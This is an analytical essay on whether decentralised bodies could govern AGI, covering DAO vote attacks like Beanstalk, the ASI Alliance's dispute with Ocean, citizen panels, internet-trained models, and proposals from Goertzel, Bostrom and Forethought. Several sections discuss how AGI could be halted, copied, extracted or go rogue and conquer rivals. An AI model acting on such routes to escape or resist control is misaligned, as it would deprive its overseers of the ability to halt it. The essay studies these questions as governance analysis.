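In April 2022, an attacker used a vote to take the reserves of Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. Beanstalk's rules let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal at once, provided someone had posted it at least a day earlier. The attacker posted a proposal that would hand over the reserves. The next day they borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. They deposited the money in Beanstalk, which gave them more than two-thirds of the votes, then approved their proposal, took the reserves and repaid the loans, all within seconds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept less than half of it.

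The software counted the votes correctly, and the proposal had met every formal requirement. When Beanstalk reopened that August, token holders still voted, but the result no longer changed the software automatically. Several members of a small group of keyholders had to sign first, which prevented a repeat of the attack by giving that group the final decision.

Attackers can also buy votes. Pahari and colleagues describe a user who bought a large number of tokens in Aave, another lending service, just for the duration of two votes. They also cite a survey of 28 attacks on DAOs, in ten of which attackers bought enough tokens on the open market to take the whole treasury. Low turnout makes this cheaper. So few members of Indexed Finance were voting that a proposal to take money from its treasury nearly passed. A prominent member raised the alarm, and others defeated the proposal at the last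 minute.

The usual defence is staking, which requires members to lock up their tokens for a set period to vote. An attacker who robbed the treasury would then be left holding tokens that nobody wanted. None of the sampled DAOs that require staking had suffered an attack by someone buying votes.

Members dislike having their money locked up, and at several DAOs they have found a way to avoid it. Curve, Angle and Frax give full voting power only to those who lock their tokens for four years, and Balancer requires one year. Intermediaries lock the tokens on members' behalf and keep the votes. In return, members receive a substitute token that pays most of the profits and that they can sell at any time. One intermediary, Convex, now has 46% of the voting power at Frax and 53% at Curve, although Curve had made its votes expensive to buy. Two others have 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer, respectively.

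Staking would probably protect a body governing AGI less well than it protects a lending service. It works because attackers care about the value of the tokens, but someone who expected to gain control of a system worth far more than all the tokens combined might accept their collapse.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

The closest thing to a test of decentralised governance among AI developers is the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Three blockchain projects formed it in March 2024: Goertzel's SingularityNET, which runs a marketplace for AI services; Fetch.ai, which builds software agents; and Ocean Protocol, which lets people share and sell data. Users of each platform paid for its services in the platform's own token. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the plan was to convert all three tokens into one that would work on every platform, and to set up a new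 foundation to manage the combined operation.

ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* describes the terms of the merger. Fetch.ai's token, FET, would become the common token, and each SingularityNET or Ocean token would convert into about 0.433 FET. At the prices of the time, the combined supply would be worth $7.6 billion. A council led by Goertzel, Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai, and Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy of Ocean would guide the merged network.

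The merger of Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean needed majority approval from each project's community. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET token holders voted to proceed, according to a later lawsuit described in CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*. The article doesn't mention a vote by Ocean's holders. A fourth project, CUDOS, joined after more community votes that September.

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance had two levels of governance. On Fetch.ai's blockchain, any holder of FET can make a proposal by putting down a deposit, and holders who have staked their tokens vote over five days, according to Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing*. They approved a major network upgrade this way in 2025. The alliance itself was a company, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, and its member organisations appointed the directors.

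On 9 October 2025 Ocean withdrew its directors and resigned. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, Ocean said it left because it needed independent control over the economics of its own token. The news site Forkast reports that Ocean also complained of pressure from Fetch.ai to convert tokens.

The dispute that followed was over roughly 700 million Ocean tokens intended for Ocean's community. On 4 November, a Fetch.ai company and three token holders sued Ocean's foundation, its founders, OceanDAO and others in a federal court in New York. According to CryptoSlate, the plaintiffs say Ocean had called OceanDAO "fully decentralized and autonomous" and had promised that smart contracts would pay out the tokens as rewards. Instead, Ocean moved the DAO's assets to a new Cayman Islands entity, Ocean Expeditions, in late June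 2025. It began converting 661 million of its tokens into 286 million FET around 1 July, and about 263 million of those, more than a tenth of all FET in circulation, went on sale. The plaintiffs say the sales depressed the price and that a small group had taken property promised to the community.

Ocean's foundation replies that OceanDAO is a separate body it doesn't control. ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* summarises and disputes the foundation's account, in which the DAO's members set up Ocean Expeditions and transferred the assets to it, and the entity raised about $22.4 million for the community. The foundation also says that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions signed the merger agreement, so the alliance never had a claim on the tokens. According to BeInCrypto, the foundation called Sheikh's accusations "false, misleading, and libelous". Its lawyer told CryptoSlate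 that the lawsuit seemed designed more for social media than for success in court.

Some of the facts can be checked because the transactions are public. According to Unchained, Bubblemaps, a company that traces tokens on blockchains, found that by 14 October nearly 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to Binance or to a private dealer. This supports the plaintiffs' account of what happened to the tokens, but it doesn't show that anyone had a duty not to move them. The $120 million is a market value, not a record of sale proceeds, so it doesn't directly contradict Ocean's much lower figure.

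It was much harder to establish who controlled OceanDAO. More than a year after the merger, Sheikh, the head of one founding member, offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people who held the keys to its wallet and could therefore move a large share of the common currency. Ocean says that Pon is the sole director of Ocean Expeditions and one of several keyholders.

The alliance didn't put its first response to a vote either. In ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the directors gave their preliminary view that Ocean had broken its contracts, and suspended the software that let Ocean's holders convert their tokens. They were taking advice on whether the community could decide what to do with 110 million FET that had not yet been through that conversion. One option was to destroy them. Acting quickly was probably sensible, but it meant company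 directors made the alliance's most urgent decision so far.

Blockworks lists the suit as pending, so the accusations remain unproven. In February 2026 the founders argued that a Manhattan court had no jurisdiction over defendants in Germany and Romania or over a decentralised organisation, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025). Goertzel, whose organisation is still a member of the alliance, told CryptoSlate that Ocean's conduct had been a very unpleasant surprise and that the alliance was still making progress.

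The episode is awkward for supporters of decentralised governance whichever side wins. If the plaintiffs are right, a few people controlled a body that had claimed to run itself. If Ocean is right, the agreement never covered one of the largest holdings of tokens in the alliance, and the other members either hadn't noticed or hadn't insisted on including it. An agreement on AGI would face the same problem if a member could move its model or data centre to a new entity that hadn't signed. However, this dispute was about money, the organisations involved were short of funds, and the remaining members have kept working together.

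### What supporters say in reply

Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025) reports that SingularityNET held the summit in Istanbul less than two weeks after Ocean left, with decentralised governance of AGI among the topics. Chris Berg, an economist, praised DAOs there as a new kind of institution. David Wood, a futurist, writes in Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025) that he wanted to ask Berg for the best real examples, because many people who had tried to put the idea into practice had lost some of their enthusiasm. There was no time for questions, so Wood hoped to raise it at the "unconference", a session whose agenda the participants set themselves. The app for proposing topics garbled the time zones, so the organisers used a sheet of paper stuck to a wall instead, and Wood concluded that decentralisation is hard.

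One badly organised afternoon is weak evidence, and he acknowledges that the previous summit's unconference, which had two full days, was widely thought a success. But even these participants, who shared a goal and wanted to cooperate, needed somebody to provide a workable timetable.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel calls governance capture "a live, unsolved engineering problem" and accepts that very large holders can take over a system in which votes depend on tokens. He says ASI:Chain, the blockchain that the alliance is building to run AI systems, will have protections against this, including weighting votes by reputation, spreading participation widely and setting constitutional limits on what the collective may do. He describes a robust system of this kind as a design goal and says he and his colleagues can't yet claim proven solutions.

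Under reputation weighting, a member's influence usually depends on a record of useful work or good conduct, which nobody can buy on an exchange. That would have stopped the Beanstalk attacker, whose record was a day old. But someone has to decide what counts as useful work, and early members may build up more reputation than newcomers can match. If members rate one another, a group can trade favourable ratings, and one person with many AI agents could imitate such a group quite cheaply.

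Constitutional limits would forbid certain actions even to a large majority, but the Ocean dispute suggests they are hard to enforce. The plaintiffs say the tokens were supposed to go only to contributors under fixed rules. If so, that limit failed because somebody still held keys that could move the tokens. A limit written into software holds only if nobody can override the software, but then nobody can correct a mistake in it either. After its loss, Beanstalk put people back in charge instead.

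These ideas have had some testing, but not the kind that matters most here. DXdao, one of the 48 organisations in the 2026 study, allocated votes by a reputation score that members couldn't sell, but its members voted on how to manage money and financial software. According to Mindplex, ASI:Chain had reached only a trial version for developers in October 2025, and Forkast later described it as still at that stage. Developers can use a trial network to check whether votes are counted correctly, but not whether the system would resist capture, because nobody yet has much reason to capture it.

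### Asking citizens

Experiments with citizens avoid bought votes, because the organisers choose the participants. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Anthropic's staff merged the popular statements into a "public constitution", trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the company's own list of principles.

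The public's list of principles and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it performed about as well on language and mathematics tests as the one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less social bias on a standard test. So ordinary people could write usable rules for a model without obviously weakening its abilities. But Anthropic had chosen the question, screened the participants, moderated the statements and decided how to turn them into principles. It didn't adopt the public constitution for its products, though in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

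The same year, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said from the start that the experiments weren't meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. The teams tried video discussions, online voting and AI systems that summarised people's views. They found that opinions could change often, that people without good internet access were hard to reach, and that seeking consensus could hide disagreement. In early 2024 OpenAI set up a small team to build on their work.

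In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey in which about 1,000 people around the world judged how its models should answer difficult requests. OpenAI found that their judgements mostly agreed with the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. Where they differed, it revised some passages and decided against other changes. The same year, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum on AI agents with Meta and several other companies. The conclusions of both the survey and the forum were advisory.

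These exercises have therefore influenced some rules without binding any developer. Their influence did not clearly grow over time. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026. Outside experts commented on it, but there was no public vote. All of the exercises concerned how a model should behave in conversation. None asked citizens whether to begin a training run or let them stop a release.

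A citizens' panel can have an effect without being binding, provided that some other body has to act on its advice. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 members of the public and a chair, recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendation, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the change, which the assembly had no power to make itself. When Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public, only the company that had asked for the recommendations had the power to adopt them.

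## Could a decentralised body control the systems that matter?

A fair vote to halt an AGI achieves nothing if the system's owner never agreed to obey the result. A decentralised body therefore has to build the first AGI itself or have some power over whoever does. In June 2026 Goertzel argued that a decentralised network is the safest place for AGI to develop. He thinks the safety of spreading control depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges.

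His own candidate is Hyperon, an AI system that he and his colleagues at SingularityNET are building. Hyperon combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, a search procedure that generates and tests small programs, and a shared store of knowledge called the Atomspace. These parts can run on many machines in different places, and the ASI:Chain network coordinates them.

| Condition | What it asks | Goertzel's claim for Hyperon on ASI:Chain |
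|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centres that governments can find and limit? | No, because Hyperon runs on scattered, ordinary hardware |
| Observability | Can people see what the system is doing and whether it has changed itself? | Yes, because people can read its reasoning steps and stored knowledge |
| Takeoff | Do improvements come gradually or in a sudden leap? | Nobody knows, but Hyperon improves in small steps that people can follow |
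| Forkability | Can someone take a copy and use it for their own ends? | They can copy the code, but not the live network that makes it capable |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network stay ahead of a breakaway group? | Yes, because each new participant improves the whole |
| Offence against defence | Does an early lead help attackers or defenders more? | Thousands of independent observers can spot and repair harm, though not in every field |
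| Stewardship | Are the people in charge both well-meaning and competent? | A broad membership under constitutional limits is closer to the public interest than a company or a state |

Most of the right-hand column describes design aims. Goertzel told Shapira that ASI:Chain would launch around the end of 2026, and nobody has yet built an AGI with Hyperon. His team has experimental agents, called OmegaClaw, that combine an ordinary language model with Hyperon's memory and reasoning and can rewrite their own code. Some have disabled themselves by doing so, so the team now tries each change on a copy first. This is a modest example of improvement in visible steps, but observability is limited because the readable parts surround a language model that Goertzel himself regards as more or less a black box.

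Goertzel names three weaknesses in his case. A defector would need only a brief lead in one field to do permanent harm if attack is easier than defence there, as with an engineered pathogen. A determined state might rebuild much of the network's advantage outside it. And he has no proven way to stop the richest members from capturing the network's governance. The record of DAOs and of his own alliance offers little reassurance on this last point.

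### How far behind are internet-trained models?

The chokepoint condition is the easiest to test, because several groups have trained language models over the internet. In a data centre, thousands of chips exchange results almost continuously over very fast links. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over ordinary home connections would take about 5,000 years. Developers have therefore found ways to send much less data. Either each participant trains a full copy of the model and only occasionally sends the others a compressed summary of its changes, or the developers divide the model into stages and each participant holds one.

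*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run so far, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Each participant held a full copy of the model, took 30 training steps alone, then sent a summary more than 146 times smaller than the full set of changes. Anyone could join without permission, but they needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which ruled out home computers. A validator scored the contributions and chose which ones to use. Fewer people took part than the schedule assumed, and the team had to extend it.

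The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier. Covenant's model did worse than Meta's on some other tests. The result was impressive for a network of strangers, but the leading companies had long since built better models.

A standard estimate of training computation is six calculations per parameter per token. For Covenant that gives about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a twentieth of the level at which the EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission. A network could therefore train a much larger model than Covenant and stay below the threshold.

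At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest completed decentralised training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional runs. The most powerful active decentralised network had about one three-hundredth of the throughput of a leading data centre. But the computation used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap in training computation would close around the middle of 2031, later than 2029, when Goertzel expects AGI.

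Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks can gather that much hardware this decade. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days. Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion. That would pay for an AI site of roughly a gigawatt, enough for a frontier training run at the end of 2025. So a decentralised network on that scale is possible. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and an AGI project would probably have to pay about as well.

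Larger networks also waste more computation. Epoch AI reports that, with the full-copy method, going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single site to get the same result, so they would do the work of about 1,700 machines in one place. Adding participants would still help, but with diminishing returns, whereas Goertzel expects increasing returns when he says the network will outrun any breakaway group.

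These figures come from training language models, and he says Hyperon's methods suit scattered hardware much better. Each part of its preferred neural networks learns mostly from nearby parts, so distant machines need to exchange less data. If he is right, we can infer little about Hyperon from the thousandfold gap. But he also told Shapira that nobody had yet scaled these methods up, so the evidence still favours companies with giant data centres.

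Those companies may also spread their hardware across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers who train over the internet from large companies that link several of their own sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a single training run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. One company's board could still make every decision about hardware spread this widely.

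### Open weights can't be called back

The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than Covenant. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that these models are a few months behind the best closed ones, and Goertzel also expects any new capability to reach everyone within months. Companies train these open-weight models in conventional data centres and then publish them. Someone who wanted a powerful model outside the leading laboratories' control would therefore do better to download one than to join an internet training run.

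A lag of a few months may still matter. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects a huge increase in capability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI. A four-month lag would cover between a third and two-thirds of that period, so open weights might keep everyone close behind until the breakthrough but not after it.

No vote can recall a published model, because its weights are an ordinary computer file. The publisher can delete the file from its website, change the licence or release a safer version, but none of this affects a copy on someone else's disk. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% would delete it on request. Ten copies would remain, and their owners could make as many more as they liked.

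A decentralised body could still refuse to publish the next model if it controlled that model before release. Its power over open weights therefore depends on authority over a developer that could otherwise keep the model to itself.

### A dilemma about hardware

If AGI needs giant data centres, a decentralised network probably won't build it first. The first system will belong to a company or a state, and token holders elsewhere will have no way to stop it. Governments might be able to, because they can regulate the buildings, the chips and the electricity. They could also share that authority, as in the example of twenty states with one data centre. Sharing it would take a treaty, and a blockchain would add little.

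If AGI runs on ordinary hardware, the network has a better chance of building it, but so does everyone else. No inspector can find every computer capable of running it, and a member who dislikes a decision can carry on in private. Goertzel accepts this, saying that the world Hyperon would create has no chokepoint left, so nobody could enforce a pause, and the only remaining question is which scattered system would be safest. But he treats the lack of a chokepoint as a given, when his own project would help to cause it. If Hyperon succeeded, it would remove the main tool governments could use against a more dangerous system.

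The world could also move from one situation to the other. Genewein and colleagues report trends in algorithms and hardware prices that make a fixed capability about 4.5 times cheaper each year. If those trends held, a system that costs $10 billion to train would cost $10 million in about four and a half years. Control over giant data centres might therefore work for the first AGI but gradually stop working against imitators. A body that relied on it would have a few years to build other defences.

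### Could anyone make a network impossible to copy?

Goertzel argues that a defector who copied the network's code would not get its intelligence, because that will come from the members' shared knowledge, reputations and dealings with one another. Large social networks have a similar protection, since anyone who copied their software would get a website with no users.

This is a good reason to think a copy would be less useful, but not that it would be safe. Users leave a poor imitation of a social network because they compare it with the original, whereas an attacker who wants a pathogen needs only a system good enough to design one. A fixed advantage over copies also doesn't keep them harmless as the network improves. Suppose a copy has a tenth of the network's ability, on some suitable scale. When the network is at five times the dangerous level, the copy is at half the dangerous level,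 but when the network reaches twenty times the dangerous level, the copy is at twice that level.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a technical remedy he calls cryptographic laterality. A reasoning system faces a huge number of possible next steps, and he thinks learning to choose well among them is the hardest part of building AGI. He would split the learned rules for choosing into encrypted pieces held on many machines, which would calculate each next step together without any of them having access to the complete rules.

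Adding two secret numbers, 7 and 5, shows how such a calculation is possible. Each number is split into three pieces that add up to it, such as 12, −9 and 4 for the 7, and −3, 6 and 2 for the 5. Three people each hold one piece of each number and add their two pieces together, giving 9, −3 and 6. These add up to 12, the correct answer, though nobody has seen the 7 or the 5. Real systems choose the pieces at random so that an incomplete set reveals nothing. They can perform much more complicated calculations this way, but slowly, so Goertzel would protect only the most sensitive choices and leave ordinary reasoning unencrypted.

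The design could also give a decentralised body the power to halt a system, which he doesn't emphasise. Suppose 100 operators hold pieces and any 60 can carry out a protected step. Sixty operators could misuse the system, but 41 could halt it by refusing to take part. If the threshold were 80, misuse would require 80 operators, but 21 could halt the system, deliberately or by accident. No company or keyholder would have to carry out the decision. However, the halt would cover only the protected steps, and operators earning money from the network might be reluctant to use it.

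This scheme also conflicts with another of his seven conditions. He argues that Hyperon is observable because people can read its reasoning, but under the scheme the rules that guide its most dangerous reasoning would never exist in readable form. He proposes audit records, proofs that disclose selected facts, and human review. These might show that the right people had approved a step, but it is less clear how an inspector could use them to find out what the rules had come to favour.

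One project already divides a model among its participants, though without Goertzel's encryption. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Each machine held one of the model's seven stages. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run, and training was 63% as efficient as on a conventional cluster. Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, says nobody ever had the complete set of weights.

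The network still depended on a single component, the Authorizer, to admit each machine, check its software and assign it to a stage. Pluralis also hosted the services that saved the model's progress. Whoever runs the Authorizer therefore has a decision right that the other participants lack. In principle, someone who got one machine into each of the seven stages could collect all the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) presents a method meant to prevent this, but its tests of reconstruction attacks used a model with only one billion parameters.

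Goertzel acknowledges several ways around his own scheme. An attacker could question the network for long enough to train an imitation on its answers, a technique known as distillation. They could also create fake members until they had enough pieces, which is the Sybil attack again. A log file might accidentally record the secret rules in plain text. An authorised group could ask for something harmful. He also concedes that the protection would be weakest at the start, before the network had learned much that a copy would lack. A breakthrough might well come during that period. Goertzel thought of the scheme only about a week before publishing it, and he describes the mathematics as a first attempt.

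Preventing copies would also remove a protection for the network's members. If a few people capture an ordinary open-source project, the rest can take the code and start again elsewhere. Members of a network that nobody could copy would have to obey its new rulers or leave with nothing. Goertzel recognises that once copies can't escape, the main danger becomes who governs the network. That makes stewardship more important, and it is the condition for which he has the least to show.

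### One controller or many?

Liron Shapira, host of the programme *Doom Debates*, raised a different objection. He couldn't see how multiple groups with superhuman AI would keep one another in balance, and he asked what would happen if one system went rogue and tried to conquer the others. Goertzel replied that superintelligences would probably form a "mindplex", something between a single mind and a society, because cooperation solves more problems than fighting. As for rogue systems, he said nobody can know how a society of superintelligences would behave.

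He worries more about the period between the first AGI and superintelligence, when people will still be trying to use these systems for their own purposes. He would rather have many groups in every country pursuing their own aims than have Trump, Xi and Putin each control an early AGI, and he considers a benevolent world government unrealistic. The comparison is reasonable, but he is claiming only that the alternative is worse. He also has a mathematical argument that a compassionate system with plentiful computing power would keep its goals as it modified itself. He hasn't managed to extend it to a system at roughly human level, so it doesn't cover the dangerous period before superintelligence.

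Bostrom (2016) develops this worry more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If developers publish their code and ideas, more of them reach the final stage of the race at about the same time. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months, or the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can accept either and stay ahead, but one with rivals just behind it could be overtaken. The more rivals there are, the more likely at least one is to skip the safety work.

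Openness might not help small players either. Bostrom points out that when everyone has the same algorithms, success depends on computing power, which favours the already rich and powerful. A small group could still win if hardware were plentiful and AGI needed only one more idea, which the group could add to everyone else's published work. He also doubts that a large number of AI systems would reliably check one another. Developers who share code are likely to build similar systems, which could all have the same flaw.

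His argument about numbers is strongest where a single actor can do irreversible harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is then about 1% with ten holders, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000.

Bostrom also acknowledged the main advantage of openness, that it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. On balance he thought closer competition would probably raise the risk of an existential catastrophe, though he called his conclusions tentative. He also pointed out that a project that starts open but reserves the right to close later can't credibly promise to share what it eventually builds.

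The opposite fear is that nobody could correct a single controller. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, accepts that more capable AI will need ever larger data centres but denies that this settles who should be in charge. It argues that Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and terrorists at the time American intelligence agencies expanded their surveillance were real threats, but that countering them wasn't worth the loss of freedom. On this view, even the most careful laboratory or the best-behaved AI shouldn't have a monopoly on intelligence, because a free society depends more on checks and balances than on good rulers.

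The essay doesn't explain how to stop a reckless holder of a dangerous system, but its warning affects Bostrom's comparison. With the invented figures above, a single controller is safer than 100 independent holders only if its yearly chance of causing a comparable disaster is below 9.5%. People who disagree about decentralisation may simply disagree about that chance, and nobody has a good way to estimate it for a government or company with unprecedented power.

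Much also depends on whether the holders can act separately. If a hundred groups each have a copy of the system, any one of them can cause the catastrophe, but a single reckless group can't if they all share one system and need sixty votes to use it. Bostrom's argument counts heavily against separate copies and much less against a shared system, which could even leave fewer developers in the race. Publishing the weights of an AGI would let every holder act alone, so it could defeat the purpose of decentralised governance.

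### Decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, whose three dimensions helped to define decentralisation, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in 2023. The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. Typical examples are technologies for cleaner indoor air and more secure software. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". Goertzel told Shapira that he is closer to d/acc than to e/acc, the movement for faster technological progress in general. But his main project is to build AGI sooner, whereas d/acc puts protection first.

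One defensive project discussed in the debate was the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's proposal to replace the world's software with programs mathematically proven to do what their designers specified. Goertzel doubted that this would guarantee safety from a rogue AGI but thought it worth doing anyway, since language models have become good at finding security flaws. He complained that hardly anyone was funding such work.

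Such measures avoid the dilemma about hardware, because they don't require control of the first AGI. A hospital can filter its air or replace vulnerable software without knowing who has the most capable system or where it is. The benefits also add up without universal agreement, as Ostrom hoped the benefits of emissions cuts would, and nobody has to trust a central authority.

Shapira likes the aim but can't see how defence would keep up if superhuman systems arrive within a few years. Speed is a serious problem because an attacker can use a new capability at once, while thousands of organisations have to pay for and install each defence. Defence against a new pathogen may be slower still. Better defences would limit what an AGI's owner could do by force, but they wouldn't give anyone else a say in how the owner trained, used or halted it.

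## What do plans built on companies, alliances or the United Nations propose instead?

Goertzel's network would have no power over anyone else who built AGI first. Other planners start with organisations that already have some influence over AI development, or at least over the governments that regulate it. Bostrom would leave AGI with companies and let investors around the world buy shares in them. Forethought, a research organisation, would entrust it to an alliance of democracies. An expert panel advising former presidents of the UN General Assembly wants the United Nations to take the lead.

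### Shares for anyone who can pay

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes a five-part plan. His main example is an imaginary American company, AGI Corp, though he says the plan could also work with several companies or in other countries.

The first part is wide ownership. AGI Corp would sell shares on the stock market to private investors, pension funds and governments, including those of America's rivals. A limit of perhaps 20% would stop any one country from buying too much.

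A company with AGI might become so rich and so important to national security that its host government would be tempted to seize it. Bostrom also wants American leaders to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could keep some of its data centres abroad as further protection.

He even suggests remote switches in the American data centres. For example, twelve foreign governments might each send a signed message at regular intervals, and the machines would run only while at least five messages arrived. At least eight governments would have to stop sending messages to shut the machines down. Influential people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

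The third part is stronger management than large companies usually have, with a board that meets more often and has the means to check on executives. Fourth, the host government would set safety rules. It could ban a product, or halt work on more advanced models until they met its standards. The fifth part is whatever international agreements states can reach, from common safety rules to arms control. These could come later, because the company could operate without them.

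Bostrom thinks this plan suits short timelines because most of it already exists. Courts already enforce property rights, investors can fund it without a parliamentary vote, and Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public. A new treaty organisation might take years to set up, and nobody would know how well it worked under pressure. Existing AI companies would also have less reason to fight a plan that leaves them in business.

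Public regulation is harder to speed up. Bostrom compares a fast takeoff to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations. Officials might need to work inside the company or meet its managers constantly, and the outcome would depend increasingly on the judgement of a few people in key positions. Investors could therefore own AGI Corp well before the government learned to supervise it.

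### Would small shareholders gain control?

Bostrom suggests separating profits from votes by issuing three classes of shares, which would all earn profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be limited to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, with the 1,000-vote shares reserved for founders and other key parties.

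Suppose AGI Corp issues 900 million one-vote shares, 90 million ten-vote shares and 10 million thousand-vote shares, and each share earns the same profit. Together the shares carry 11.8 billion votes. Holders of the one-vote shares receive 90% of the profits but cast less than 8% of the votes. Holders of the thousand-vote shares receive 1% of the profits and cast almost 85% of the votes. If only 0.1% of the shares had a thousand votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 0.1% could outvote everyone else.

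Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread as well. But small shareholders would have little control even if every share had one vote. Someone who invests $1,000 in a company worth $1 trillion owns a billionth of it. If the company becomes a hundred times more valuable, their shares are worth $100,000, which could change their life, but they still have only a billionth of the votes.

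Small investors can combine their votes, but fund managers often cast those votes for them. Bostrom cites research finding that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies. He compares this to citizens delegating power to politicians. The comparison seems generous, since people mostly choose a fund for its costs and returns, and fund managers don't have to campaign on how they will vote about AI.

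People in much of the world can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but the founders of each company can outvote all its other shareholders. Even a majority of shareholders normally just elects the directors and leaves decisions about training runs to them.

Governments could gain more influence, because directors would find it hard to ignore a state fund that held 20% of a company with one vote per share. Foreign governments could also regulate AGI Corp's products at home or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their soil if the United States broke its promises. These powers are useful mainly to countries with large markets or savings. Bostrom suggests that charities and public funds could buy shares for people too poor to invest, but the plan doesn't require anyone to do this.

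He generally answers complaints about fairness by asking what the alternative would be. If the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. He compares this with share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. An American national project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. However, this estimate only covers who owns shares, and special voting classes could make control much more concentrated than ownership.

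A more serious problem is that the host government could keep the best systems for itself. A Chinese fund might own a fifth of AGI Corp and collect a fifth of its dividends while the US government forbade the company to sell its most capable models to China. Bostrom accepts that rivals might build their own AGI for this reason. America's partners have begun to worry about access too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Participants said many members wanted reassurance that they could still use American models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

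Bostrom replies that rivals would have even stronger reasons to compete with a nationalised project or a privately held company, which would give them neither profits nor votes. That is a good reason to prefer his plan to those two, but it gives less reason to expect much improvement on the present, because several leading developers already have public shareholders.

The protections against seizure might also hinder safety rules. An order to switch off a profitable model for a year would feel a lot like confiscation to a shareholder. The investors and foreign governments that Bostrom relies on to resist a seizure would have similar reasons to resist such an order.

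### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an alliance that would build AGI together. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States initially held most of the votes. Its author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but wants a concrete plan ready in case some event suddenly changes political opinion.

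The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. Ideally, the smaller founders would form a coalition first and then bargain with Washington together.

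Before AGI arrives, these states would need to sign the treaty, raise the money, hire one or more companies to develop the system, and spread data centres across their territories. Forethought wants the training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, so that the project has enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. It expects the largest run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, after which governments may find it politically difficult to pay for anything bigger.

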